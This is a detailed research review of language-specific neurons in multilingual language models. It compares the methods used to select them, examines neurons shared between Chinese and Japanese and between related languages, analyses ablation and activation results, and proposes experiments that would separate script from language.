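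This is good evidence that topic doesn't explain the neurons as a group. FLORES+ has the same content in every language, so disrupting neurons that track places or species should harm all seven languages about equally, with a ratio near 1. The result is weak evidence about individual neurons, because a minority that track topics could go unnoticed if the others produce the group's effect. It also doesn't rule out script, tokens or word frequency, which still change with the language in FLORES+.

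FLORES+ also resembles Wikipedia in style, so a test on less similar text is useful. On school maths problems in five languages, the same intervention lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by an average of 9.4 percentage points in the labelled language and 0.2 points in the others. Maths problems have little in common with encyclopedia articles except the language and features that come with it, such as script. Tang and colleagues also used text from outside Wikipedia in their GPT-4-graded test, which consisted of translations of one set of questions on many topics.

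### Selecting neurons on two corpora

Neither of these tests shows whether a second corpus would lead to the same neurons. Studies with different corpora agree on roughly which layers the neurons are in, but two lists can have the same distribution over layers without sharing any neurons. Tang and colleagues used Wikipedia and Kojima and colleagues used translated sentences, and both found the neurons mainly in the first and last layers. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) scored neurons by how strongly their activations correlate with a language label, using 1,000 sentences in each of five languages. The strongest correlations also tended to be in the first and last layers.

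The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from the culture experiment, which ran one score on two corpora in the same six languages. If 43.3 percent of the neurons on each list are also on the other, the Jaccard similarity is

0.433 / (2 − 0.433) ≈ 0.28

Verma and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.25 between neurons selected on native and romanized text in Llama-3-8B. A change of corpus may therefore alter the list of selected neurons almost as much as a change of script. The comparison is rough because it assumes lists of equal length, the two studies used different languages and models, and MUREL differs from Wikipedia much more than one ordinary corpus differs from another. Even so, some of the change under romanization may not be due to script.

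No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have selected language-specific neurons on two ordinary corpora and compared the lists. Verma and colleagues could do this with almost no new data, because their word-shuffling experiment already used FLORES+ and two other datasets. They could run LAPE separately on each dataset, using the languages that all three cover, and check whether the neuron lists from different datasets are as similar as lists from two halves of the same dataset. If they were much less similar, many of the language labels would depend on the choice of text.

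## Neurons shared by languages with a common script

Many neurons that respond to one language also respond to another. Those that respond to several languages but not all are called mixed units. A neuron that is active on Hindi and Marathi but not on French could be tracking the Devanagari script, words the two languages share, or grammar they inherited from a common ancestor. Hindi and Marathi have all three in common, so separating these explanations requires pairs of languages that share only some of these features.

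### What script, vocabulary and kinship each predict

Pairs of languages fall into four groups, depending on whether they are related and whether they use the same script. Pairs in any of these groups can share vocabulary, because languages also borrow words from unrelated languages.

| Languages | Related | Script | Words in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi and Marathi, Indonesian and Malay, Spanish and Portuguese | Yes | Same | Many, often with the same spelling |
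| Hindi and Urdu | Yes | Different | Very many, in different letters |
| Chinese and Japanese | No | Partly the same | Many, often with the same characters |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese | No | Same | Few |
| Chinese and Vietnamese | No | Different | Many, in different letters |
| English and Chinese | No | Different | Few |

Japanese took its characters and thousands of words from Chinese. Vietnamese also borrowed heavily from Chinese, but now uses Latin letters. The word for "university" is 大学 in Chinese and Japanese, and đại học in Vietnamese. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) describes Hindi and Urdu as mostly mutually intelligible, and as historically two standardized dialects of Hindustani.

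If script alone determined which neurons languages share, Hindi would share many with Marathi and hardly any with Urdu. If common ancestry alone determined it, Hindi would share many with both, and Chinese would share hardly any with Japanese. If shared vocabulary were enough, regardless of spelling, Hindi would share neurons with Urdu, and Chinese would share them with Vietnamese. If the shared words also had to consist of the same tokens, neither of those pairs would share many neurons, but Chinese and Japanese still would.

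### Chinese and Japanese

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* gives the most detailed counts. Its method assigned 654 of the 3,626 selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B to sets of two or three of the seven languages studied. The table shows the four most common sets. The last column gives neuron counts for the same sets under Zhang and colleagues' method, which counts a neuron as shared if its activation probability exceeds a threshold in more than one language.

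| Set of languages | Distribution-aware method | Method of Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese | 232 | 407 |
| French and Spanish | 129 | 467 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese | 78 | 187 |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese | 26 | 268 |

The distribution-aware method tied 403 neurons to Chinese. Of these, 376 (93.3 percent) belong to sets that include other languages, and 232 (57.6 percent) belong to the Chinese-Japanese set. Chinese is the only language with more than half of its neurons in a single shared set.

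By this method, Chinese and Japanese share more neurons than French and Spanish, which both descend from Latin. Chinese and Japanese have no known common ancestor, so shared descent can't be the only cause of shared neurons. Their grammar is also very different, since Chinese verbs have no endings and come before the object, while Japanese verbs have many endings and come at the end of the clause.

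The neurons that Chinese and Japanese do not share are further evidence that these neurons track characters. Only 27 neurons are specific to Chinese, compared with 247 for Japanese. We would expect this if the neurons track writing, because most common Chinese characters also occur in Japanese text, while Japanese also uses two sets of signs called kana, which Chinese lacks. The other two models for which the paper gives these counts show the same imbalance, with 44 Chinese and 235 Japanese neurons in SmolLM3-3B, and 113 and 663 in Qwen3-4B. If most of these neurons tracked the languages themselves, it would be hard to explain why Chinese has so few of its own, especially in Qwen, which was trained on a great deal of Chinese text.

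Neurons that respond to any non-Latin script could also explain the overlap between Chinese and Japanese, but results from a larger sample make this less likely. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, applied LAPE to 18 languages, including Russian, Tamil and Thai, and still found the overlap. A neuron equally active for all five non-Latin languages in that sample would have an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, compared with 0.69 for one active only for Chinese and Japanese, so LAPE would be less likely to select the five-language neuron.

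Mixed neurons are concentrated near the model's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, 166 of the 654 mixed neurons (25 percent) are in the last layer, compared with 7.5 percent of the single-language ones. Only 4 mixed neurons are in the first three layers, where one would expect more if they mainly detected shared characters in the input. Their position suggests that many instead help determine the next token, for example by making Chinese characters more likely, which is useful in both Chinese and Japanese. However, the counts by layer cover all mixed neurons, and the Chinese-Japanese ones may be distributed differently.

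### Latin letters are not enough

Indonesian and Vietnamese are unrelated but both use Latin letters, and Llama-3.1-8B has only 26 neurons specific to that pair. Three times as many neurons are shared by Vietnamese, Chinese and Japanese. A common alphabet is therefore not enough for two languages to share many neurons of this kind.

These counts don't show that few neurons respond to Latin letters. English, French, Spanish, Indonesian and Vietnamese all use them, so a neuron that tracked Latin script would be active for all five. The distribution-aware method labels each neuron with the smaller group of languages, so it would put this neuron in the Chinese-Japanese set. The Indonesian-Vietnamese set can contain only neurons that respond differently to these two languages than to the other three. The same is true of French and Spanish, so Latin script alone cannot explain their 129 neurons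 either.

Raw counts also favour languages with many neurons. Jaccard similarity corrects for this, and the published counts are enough to limit its range. Chinese and Japanese share at least 310 neurons, the sum of the two sets in the table that include both. They can share at most 371, the number of Japanese neurons in sets of any kind. With 403 Chinese neurons and 618 Japanese ones, the similarity is at least

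310 / (403 + 618 − 310) ≈ 0.44

and at most 0.57. The same calculation for other pairs gives much lower values:

| Languages | Lowest possible similarity | Highest possible similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Chinese and Vietnamese | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| French and Spanish | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian and Vietnamese | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Vietnamese surprisingly overlaps more with Chinese than with Indonesian. Borrowed words are one possible reason, but the 78 neurons assigned to Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese could also have a simpler explanation. Most Vietnamese words have diacritics that mark tones and vowels, so a neuron that responds to unaccented Latin letters would be much more active on English, French, Spanish and Indonesian than on those three languages. The method would label it "Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese" because that is the smaller group, even though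 the neuron responds to something those languages mostly lack. Checking whether these neurons are active on Vietnamese text would settle this.

The ranking of the sets also depends on the selection method. Under Zhang and colleagues' method, French and Spanish share slightly more neurons than Chinese and Japanese, and Vietnamese appears more often with Indonesian than with Chinese and Japanese. The distribution-aware method is stricter, since in Llama-3.1-8B no language in the set may have an overlap coefficient above 0.40 with any language outside it. Both methods find hundreds of neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese, which is evidence that kinship is not the only cause. The evidence against Latin script as a cause is weaker because it comes mainly from the stricter method.

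### When training data puts languages together

The Chinese-Japanese set is also the largest in Aya-23-8B, a model trained for many languages. It contains 355 neurons, and the next largest sets are French-Spanish and then Indonesian-Vietnamese.

In Qwen3-4B, the most common set of languages that includes English is English and Chinese, which share neither a script nor an ancestor. In the other two models tested, it is English, French and Spanish. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes this difference to Qwen's specialization in Chinese, which makes Chinese as major a language as English in that model. If so, some mixed neurons may track how familiar a language is to the model, or how common its tokens were in training.

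Rahmanisa and colleagues found a similar grouping among languages with little training data: Quechua, Haitian Creole and Swahili share neurons. They found this surprising and interpret it as a possible sign of more general neurons. The three languages are unrelated and come from different continents. They all use Latin letters, but so do many languages in the sample that have more training data. These three may stand apart because the model knows them poorly and splits their words into many pieces.

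They also report a moderate overlap between Vietnamese and Thai, which differ in family and script, and suggest regional or historical ties. Thai and Vietnamese also share some grammatical traits, such as verbs without endings. The overlap shows that languages can share selected neurons without a common script or a close relationship, but it does not show why they do.

### Overlap between close relatives

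Studies have consistently found that closely related languages with the same script share many neurons. Rahmanisa and colleagues found strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay, and some among Italian, French and Portuguese. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more overlap between related languages than unrelated ones across several models and 12 languages.

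The clearest figures are for Germanic languages. The overlaps that Gurgurov and colleagues found correspond to a Jaccard similarity of about 0.61 for Swedish and Danish and about 0.50 for Dutch and Afrikaans. The value for Dutch and Afrikaans is lower because the shared neurons make up only 59 percent of the Afrikaans set, which is larger than the Dutch set. Both values are much higher than for French and Spanish under the distribution-aware method, but the two studies used different scores and different samples of languages.

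All these languages use Latin letters, so we can't tell from the overlap alone whether it comes from kinship or script. Script alone is an unlikely explanation, since Latin-script languages that are less closely related share fewer neurons. Distant kinship doesn't seem to be enough either. Hindi is Indo-European, like Swedish, but Gurgurov and colleagues found that languages with non-Latin scripts, including Hindi, had minimal overlap with Latin-script languages. Close relatives share spellings, common words and grammatical endings, any of which could explain the overlap.

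In 2024, Zhao and colleagues reported more neuron overlap within language families, with Spanish, French and English as their example. All three are Indo-European, but so are German and Russian, which were also in their sample. English is more closely related to German than to French, although it borrowed much of its vocabulary from French and Latin. Shared vocabulary therefore fits their example at least as well as common ancestry does. They also found much less overlap in BLOOMZ, a model for 46 languages, so the amount of overlap depends on the model as well as on the languages.

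Haitian Creole, which overlaps with French in the study by Rahmanisa and colleagues, is a more informative case. Most of its words come from French, but its grammar is very different and its spelling follows pronunciation. For example, the French "école" ("school") is "lekòl" in Haitian Creole. The overlap therefore suggests that shared vocabulary matters even when the spelling has changed. This evidence is not conclusive, because many short words are still spelled alike and Haitian Creole also overlaps with Quechua and Swahili.

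The same study tested whether activating a language's neurons can favour that language over a close relative. The researchers gave models incomplete factual sentences in one language and raised the activations of another language's neurons to levels typical for that language. They then counted how often the answer in the second language became more likely relative to the answer in the first. With English sentences and Malay neurons, this happened in 95 to 99 percent of cases. With Indonesian sentences and Malay neurons, it happened in 48 to 57 percent of cases in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, about the rate expected by chance. SeaLLMs, a model trained mainly on Southeast Asian languages, reached 86 percent in one setting but only 53 percent in another.

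The test set excluded items with identical answers in any two of the languages, so the low scores suggest that many of the Malay neurons promote Indonesian about as much as Malay. These neurons may respond to spellings the two languages share, or to a broader category in which the model groups both languages.

### Hindi with Marathi, Nepali and Urdu

The most useful comparison would be between the neurons Hindi shares with Marathi or Nepali, which use the same script, and those it shares with Urdu, which is more closely related but uses Arabic script. No published study of language-associated neurons or SAE features seems to have made this comparison.

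The closest neuron-level work is *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), which tested a model that answers questions about images. It ablated neurons associated with six Indian language-and-culture groups, including Hindi, Marathi and Urdu. The effects were small and did not depend on shared script or on how closely the languages are related. For example, ablating the Urdu neurons raised accuracy on Tamil by 3.7 points, and ablating the Marathi neurons raised accuracy on Marathi by 4 points. Because the study selected neurons for culture, it provides little evidence about language.

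*Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages* (2025) studied behaviour rather than neurons. It trained models to grade translations from English into Hindi or Urdu and compared their grades with human ratings. On Hindi, the correlation was 0.58 for the model trained on Hindi and 0.48 for the model trained on Urdu. On Urdu, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.39 and 0.40 respectively. What a model learns from Hindi can therefore be useful for Urdu despite the different script, but grading also depends on skills that apply to any language. The paper suggests that the quality of the ratings may explain why transfer from Urdu to Hindi was weaker.

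Comparing Hindi with Nepali would have its own confound. *Pivot Language for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2025) notes that the two languages share Devanagari and much of their vocabulary, and that translating between them requires little change in word order. If they shared many neurons, the reason could be the script, the vocabulary or the similar word order.

Comparing Hindi with Urdu would also help explain the similarity of about 0.25 that Verma and colleagues found between native and romanized text in Llama-3-8B. Unlike the romanized text, Urdu in Arabic script is ordinary training text. If the similarity between Hindi and Urdu were much higher than 0.25, unfamiliar spelling would be a good explanation for the low value under romanization. A similarly low value would suggest that the neurons depend on script even in familiar text. The comparison would need to allow for differences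 in formal vocabulary, which Hindi takes largely from Sanskrit and Urdu from Persian and Arabic.

### How tokens, words and grammar produce overlap

The most direct cause of overlap is a shared token. Indonesian and Malay both use "yang" ("which") and "dan" ("and") often, so a neuron that responds to these tokens will be active in both. Shared tokens can also explain overlap near the output, where a neuron that makes "yang" more likely is useful for either language.

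Shared words can cause overlap without shared tokens if the model learns that two spellings represent the same word. "Kitāb" ("book") is written किताब in Hindi and کتاب in Urdu, with no letter in common. A neuron could respond to both if an earlier layer has connected them, perhaps through their pronunciation or because they occur in similar sentences. One would expect this overlap in the middle layers rather than the first or last, where the two scripts require different tokens. If the neuron also responded to the English word "book", it would be tracking the meaning, and a selection score would probably exclude it.

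Grammar could also produce overlap. Swedish and Danish both attach "the" to the end of a noun, as in "huset" ("the house"), and a neuron could respond to this construction in both. But one construction affects too few tokens for the neuron to pass LAPE's filter or the overlap threshold of the distribution-aware method. Grammar could explain the mixed neurons in these studies only if they responded to something present almost everywhere in the text, such as general word order.

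### Testing the explanations with cognates

Cognates are words that descend from the same earlier word. They are useful here because some have kept the same spelling in related languages while others have not. Swedish and Danish both have "hus" ("house"), whereas "much" is "mycket" in Swedish and "meget" in Danish. For "boy", they use the unrelated words "pojke" and "dreng". Measuring a shared Swedish-Danish neuron on many word pairs of each type would help to show what it tracks:

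| If the neuron tracks | hus / hus | mycket / meget | pojke / dreng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | Active in both | Inactive | Inactive |
| Shared words, even with different spellings | Active in both | Active in both | Inactive |
| Swedish and Danish in general | Active in both | Active in both | Active in both |

Both words in each pair have the same meaning, so meaning could not explain more activity on cognates than on unrelated words. The researcher would have to exclude cognates that share tokens, as they might if the tokenizer splits off the ending "-et". The words should also occur in comparable sentences, because a neuron that tracks the language may respond only when the context shows which language it is.

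Adding Korean to the comparison of Chinese and Japanese would also help separate script from grammar. Korean has many words of Chinese origin, such as 대학 ("university"), but modern Korean text rarely contains Chinese characters. Its word order and particles are similar to those of Japanese. A neuron that tracks characters should be active only for Chinese and Japanese, while one that tracks grammar should be active for Japanese and Korean. A neuron active for all three may be tracking shared vocabulary or, if the sample includes no other languages with non-Latin scripts, any non-Latin script. Gurgurov and colleagues included all three languages in their sample of 21, so this comparison would require no new data.

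A regression over many language pairs could separate the effect of shared ancestry from that of shared script. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Linguistic Universals*, propose this for SAE features but have not yet reported results. They plan to use Goldfish, a collection of small models, each trained on a single language. For each pair of languages, they would run translations of the same sentences through the two models, match features whose activations rise and fall on the same sentences, and average the correlations of the matched features. They would then test whether this average depends on language family, grammatical similarity or script.

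The models share neither a vocabulary nor weights, so shared token IDs could not cause the similarity. But the method would mainly match features for content, such as sport or numbers, which vary from sentence to sentence. A feature that is active throughout one language hardly varies and would be hard to match, so the design would need changes before it could be used to explain language-associated units.

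### What lists of single-language neurons do with mixed units

A method for finding neurons specific to one language also has to handle neurons that respond to more than one. Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of Chinese tokens, 45 percent of Japanese tokens and almost no others. If its entropy is low enough, LAPE assigns it to Chinese alone at a threshold of 0.554. SAE-LAPE would exclude an SAE feature with the same probabilities from its language-specific list at a ratio of 0.5 but count it as Chinese at 0.8.

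Assigning each mixed neuron to one language seems to have inflated the count for Chinese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B and selected 4,587 neurons. The counts for the seven languages add up to that total, so each neuron must have received only one label, although Tang and colleagues' original procedure allows several. Chinese received 715 neurons, whereas the distribution-aware method classifies 27 as specific to Chinese. Many of the 715 are probably mixed, since zeroing them also harms the model's Japanese.

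Dropping mixed neurons has the opposite effect. This may help explain why LAPE found a moderate number of Hindi and Russian neurons in ParsBERT, the Persian model, but few or none for English, French, German and Turkish. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* suggests that the model either encodes the identity of the last four languages weakly or distributes it across shared neurons. All four use Latin letters, and Persian doesn't. LAPE might well discard a neuron that responds equally to all four, because its entropy would be at least ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A language that shares its script with no other language doesn't lose neurons in this way.

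## What switching neurons off can show

A selection score measures only where a neuron is active. To show that the neurons they find matter for Hindi, researchers ablate them, replacing their activations with zero or a mean value, and measure how much worse the model performs. If the model gets much worse at Hindi and stays about as good at English, French and Chinese, the label "Hindi neurons" seems justified. Tang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both defended their labels this way in 2024.

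Such a result shows that the model uses the neurons, which activity alone can't show, but not what the model uses them for. Suppose every neuron in the set only makes Devanagari letters more likely as the next token. Removing the set would harm Hindi and spare English, French and Chinese, which aren't written in Devanagari. Removing a set of true Hindi neurons would give the same result. To tell the two apart, one must also measure the harm to Marathi or romanized Hindi.

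### Harm to Chinese and Japanese

Chinese and Japanese provide a real example. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* measures how much replacing the activations of a language's neurons with their average on other languages raises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a text:

NLL = −(1/T) Σ ln P(token t | earlier tokens)

Here T is the number of tokens in the text. Perplexity is e to the power of the NLL, so a rise of 1 nat multiplies perplexity by about 2.7.

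In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing the 232 neurons that the method assigns to Chinese and Japanese together raised the NLL of Wikipedia text by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. Replacing the 27 neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the Chinese NLL by only 0.01. If the sample had not included Japanese, a search would probably have labelled many of the 232 neurons "Chinese", and the rise in Chinese NLL would have seemed to confirm the label.

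The evidence is better for French. Replacing the French neurons raised the NLL of French by 1.21 nats, while replacing one language's neurons raised the NLL of other languages by an average of 0.006 nats across all seven single-language sets. Four of the other six languages tested also use Latin letters, so the French neurons can't simply be making those letters more likely, though they could still be making common French tokens more likely.

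### The replacement value and the size of the change

The same study reports that switching off its single-language neurons does 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as switching off LAPE's, measured on Wikipedia text and averaged over the seven languages. This figure depends partly on the value that replaces each neuron's activation. The same calculation gives a ratio of only about 2.4 when it uses the study's results for setting the neurons to zero.

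English accounts for much of the difference. Replacing the activations of the method's 188 English neurons with their averages on other languages raised the NLL of English by 1.47 nats, but zeroing them raised it by only 0.01. These activations are already close to zero on English text, so zeroing hardly changes them. A set of neurons may therefore affect the model's predictions even when zeroing it has little effect.

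The opposite error is also possible. The method selects neurons whose activations differ greatly between languages, so replacing an activation with its average on other languages moves it a long way. Perhaps moving any neurons that far would do as much damage. To test this, the study took random neurons from outside the selected sets, matched to them in number and layer, and moved each one by the same number of standard deviations:

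d = |μ_other − μ_target| / σ

In this formula, μ_target is a selected neuron's mean activation on its own language, μ_other is its mean on the other languages, and σ is its standard deviation across all the languages. The distances averaged between 1.6 and 2.2 standard deviations, depending on the language. Moving the random neurons raised the NLL by 0.013 nats, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons. It also raised the NLL on the other languages by 0.013, so the effect was not selective. The results for SmolLM3-3B were similar, at 0.010 for the random neurons and 1.395 for the selected ones.

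This is a much better control than ablating random neurons without matching the distance, because it shows that the damage depends on which neurons are changed, not just on the size of the change. But it doesn't separate language from script. Random neurons mostly track neither, so ablating a set of Devanagari detectors would damage Hindi more than this control does, just as ablating a set of Hindi neurons would.

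### Neurons kept or lost when the script changes

Verma and colleagues addressed the question more directly by ablating neurons they had already sorted by script. From the romanization experiment, they took the neurons selected only on native text and those selected on both native and romanized text. They replaced these neurons' activations with English means on Hindi text and with Hindi means on English text. From the word-shuffling experiment, they took the neurons selected only on normal text and those selected on both normal and shuffled text, and set their activations to zero. In each case they ablated the neurons in all layers at once and tested on 100 FLORES+ sentences per language.

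The results are ratios of perplexity after the intervention to perplexity before it, so values above 1 mean worse predictions:

| Neurons ablated | English, Llama-3.2-1B | English, Llama-3-8B | Hindi, Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native text only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 7.74 |
| Native and romanized text | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Normal text only | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.08 | 0.86 |
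| Normal and shuffled text | 1.12 | 0.93 | 2.79 | 4.35 |

Equal numbers of random neurons gave ratios between about 0.95 and 1.06. These neurons came from anywhere in the model, and Verma and colleagues did not match the distance the neurons moved.

The ratio of 0.31 seems to mean that the smaller model predicted Hindi far better without its Hindi neurons. Verma and colleagues explain that many of the model's continuations switched from Hindi to fluent English, which is easier for it to predict. This explanation works if they measured perplexity on the model's own output. If they measured it on the original Hindi sentences, as their description suggests, a model that had shifted toward English should have predicted them worse. Perplexity did rise in Llama-3-8B, where the same intervention multiplied it by 7.74. They cite both results as signs of extreme sensitivity, but perplexity fell in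 one model and rose in the other, and the English result also reverses between the models.

The starting perplexities are also oddly high. In Llama-3.2-1B, a ratio of 1.50 on English corresponds to an average rise of 1,177, which implies an initial perplexity of about 2,400, whereas language models usually score in the tens on ordinary English sentences. Something in the setup may have made the text unusually hard to predict, which might also explain why removing neurons sometimes seemed to help.

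Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on the neurons that stay selected when the surface of the text changes. The shuffling experiment mostly supports this. Zeroing the neurons kept under shuffling harmed Hindi much more than zeroing those lost, and Chinese showed the same pattern, with ratios of 1.22 and 0.94 in the smaller model. In Llama-3-8B, however, zeroing the kept neurons did not harm English or French. The romanization experiment fits the conclusion poorly, because zeroing the neurons kept across scripts had little effect in either model, while zeroing those selected only on native text had by far the largest effects.

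The number of neurons in each set may explain both patterns. Only about a fifth of the neurons on the native list are also on the romanized one, whereas about three quarters stay on the list under shuffling, so the set with the greater effect in each experiment was probably also the larger one. Each set's random control has the same number of neurons as the set, but that doesn't correct for size differences between sets. Dividing the change in NLL by the number of neurons would be a first step toward correcting for them.

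The English sets need a different interpretation from the Hindi ones. The English text was the same in both runs, so a neuron could lose its English label only because the text in the other languages had changed. A neuron that makes Latin letters more likely would lose its label this way. The harm to English in the smaller model could therefore come partly from switching off such neurons.

The most telling evidence comes from samples of the output. When Verma and colleagues zeroed the Hindi neurons that were still selected after the text was shuffled, the smaller model sometimes changed script in the middle of a word. It wrote किरायेदारों ("tenants") as "किरायedarों", using Latin letters for roughly the same sounds. The word was still Hindi, but part of it was no longer in Devanagari. Zeroing random neurons, or neurons selected only on normal text, did not cause this. In other samples the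 model switched to English altogether, so the set seems to affect both script and language. An evaluation that measured only harm to Hindi would not have distinguished these two failures.

### Choosing neurons by their contribution

One objection to all these sets is that a neuron can be very active on Hindi and contribute little to the model's predictions. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, therefore select neurons by relevance instead of activity. They start from the model's output score and work backward, dividing the score among the neurons of each layer according to how much each contributed. The total stays the same from one layer to the next:

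Σ R in layer l = Σ R in layer l − 1

This gives each neuron a relevance R for every text. For each language, Le and Li then calculate the kurtosis of these values, a measure of how far a few extreme values dominate:

kurtosis = mean[(R − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's relevance over the texts. The target neurons have high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others.

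Kurtosis is a strange measure for this purpose. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 98, but the kurtosis is only 1 if the relevance is 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest. A neuron that matters only in Hindi texts about cricket could score higher than one that matters in nearly all Hindi texts. But Le and Li use kurtosis only to find candidates, and treat ablation as the test.

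They zeroed the selected neurons in Llama 2 7B and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 25:

| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |

Zeroing LAPE's neurons never lowered a score by more than 1.2 points, so the relevance method clearly finds neurons that matter more for these tests. It is less clear that those neurons are specific to one language. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons reduced the model's Vietnamese score to chance, but it also removed about half of its margin over chance in English. Zeroing the English neurons removed 53 percent of that margin in English, 69 percent in Chinese and 75 percent in Vietnamese.

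Le and Li's own measure partly hides this. LangSpec-F1 is the harmonic mean of two quantities:

precision = D / (D + D_other)

recall = D / S

D is the drop in the target language, D_other is the largest drop in any other language, and S is the original score in the target language. For the Vietnamese neurons, precision is 14.9 / (14.9 + 10.6), or 0.58, and recall is 0.40, which gives a combined score of 0.47. That is the highest combined score in these tests, but a precision of 0.5 would mean that another language dropped as much as the target language. The Chinese neurons had a combined score of 0.08, lower than the 0.15 for an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

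Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive, a description that fits some of their results better than others. When they zeroed the same Vietnamese neurons in the chat version of the model, accuracy fell by 12 points in Vietnamese and by less than 3 in English and Chinese. But even a perfectly selective set would not show whether the neurons track language or script, because a neuron that makes Devanagari tokens more likely contributes to nearly every prediction in Hindi text and so would also have high relevance.

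### When the neurons are switched on

If the neurons hold the model's ability in a language, activating them might improve its performance in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on a task in English and tested them on the same task in other languages, with the test language's neurons fixed at values typical for that language. In one task, XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

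In Llama 3.1, fixing LAPE's neurons at their mean values changed accuracy from 75.0 to 75.2 percent in Hindi, from 70.0 to 70.4 in Urdu and from 80.5 to 79.5 in Vietnamese. Fine-tuning the language's neurons did not help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results. These results are little evidence about whether the neurons are labelled correctly, because a model that is reading Hindi has presumably already activated its Hindi neurons. Fixing them at the mean adds nothing and removes any variation that the model was using, so the score might not improve even if the labels were correct.

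Mondal and colleagues' results for zeroing are more informative. Zeroing LAPE's neurons in Llama 3.1 made the model much worse at predicting text in the target language, but lowered Hindi accuracy on XNLI only from 75.0 to 74.4 percent. The model could evidently still understand Hindi well enough to choose among three labels. On XQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a passage, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 38 to 23 percent in Hindi and from 56 to 33 percent in Chinese. These drops are hard to reconcile with their claim that zeroing does not degrade performance significantly.

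One explanation is that many of these neurons help the model produce words in the target language and matter less for understanding it. Switching off the distribution-aware neurons lowered accuracy on a reading test in the target language by an average of 4.9 points, but the test scored each answer by the probability the model assigned to its wording, so the drop is compatible with this explanation. If the neurons mainly help with output, they could affect the choice of script, among other things.

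Activating neurons does not reliably control the output language either. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, applied Kojima and colleagues' method to chat models whose prompts named the language to answer in. They report that activating that language's neurons reduced the share of answers in the wrong language by an average of 0.83 percentage points. The individual results in their table average about 2.5 points, which is still small. Effects ranged from a reduction of 47 points for Japanese in BLOOMZ to an increase of 21 points for Indonesian in the same model on another task. Tokens of the target language usually became more likely, but often not likely enough to be chosen. The intervention also changed the content of answers, even when their language stayed the same.

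Some evidence suggests that certain neurons do more than select a script. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* tried to switch Llama-3.1-8B from English to other languages by moving its English neurons to their non-English averages and activating the target language's neurons. When it moved only the English neurons with negative average activations on English text, 90 percent of the outputs intended to be French were in French, compared with none when it moved only those with positive averages. English and French both use Latin letters, so controlling script alone could not have produced this difference.

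### Testing Hindi neurons on romanized Hindi and Marathi

A more decisive experiment would ablate one fixed set of neurons and measure the harm to several texts. Suppose a researcher has selected the set on Hindi in Devanagari, and ablating it harms that text. The next step is to repeat the ablation, with the same replacement values, on romanized Hindi and on a Marathi translation of the same sentences. In the Marathi text, the researcher would also separate the tokens that are common in Hindi from the others. Each hypothesis predicts a different pattern:

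| If the neurons track | Romanized Hindi | Marathi, tokens common in Hindi | Marathi, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Harmed | Spared | Spared |
| Devanagari letters | Spared | Harmed | Harmed |
| Common Hindi tokens | Spared | Harmed | Spared |

Topic could not explain the result, because the three texts have the same content, but the test would not separate letters from byte fragments.

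Since the versions differ in their number of tokens, the total harm to a sentence is easier to compare than the harm per token:

H = Σ (−ln P_after + ln P_before)

P_before and P_after are the probabilities of each token before and after the ablation. If H averaged 30 nats for Hindi in Devanagari, 6 for romanized Hindi and 24 for Marathi, which is also written in Devanagari, most of the effect would follow the script. This could happen because each neuron responds to both the script and the language, or because some neurons respond to Devanagari and others to Hindi. To find out which, the researcher could split the set into neurons that stay active on romanized Hindi and those that don't, and ablate each group separately.

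Controls should include known script detectors as well as random neurons. One could select neurons that are active on Hindi, Marathi and Nepali but not on languages in other scripts, and ablate as many of them as there are Hindi neurons in the same layers. If ablating these script detectors harmed Hindi as selectively as ablating the Hindi neurons did, the usual comparison with English and French would not be evidence that the Hindi neurons track the language rather than its script.

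If the model reads romanized Hindi badly, a small drop in performance on it would be ambiguous. The researcher could therefore also select neurons using Serbian text in Cyrillic, switch them off, and measure the harm to the same sentences in Latin letters and to their Russian translation.

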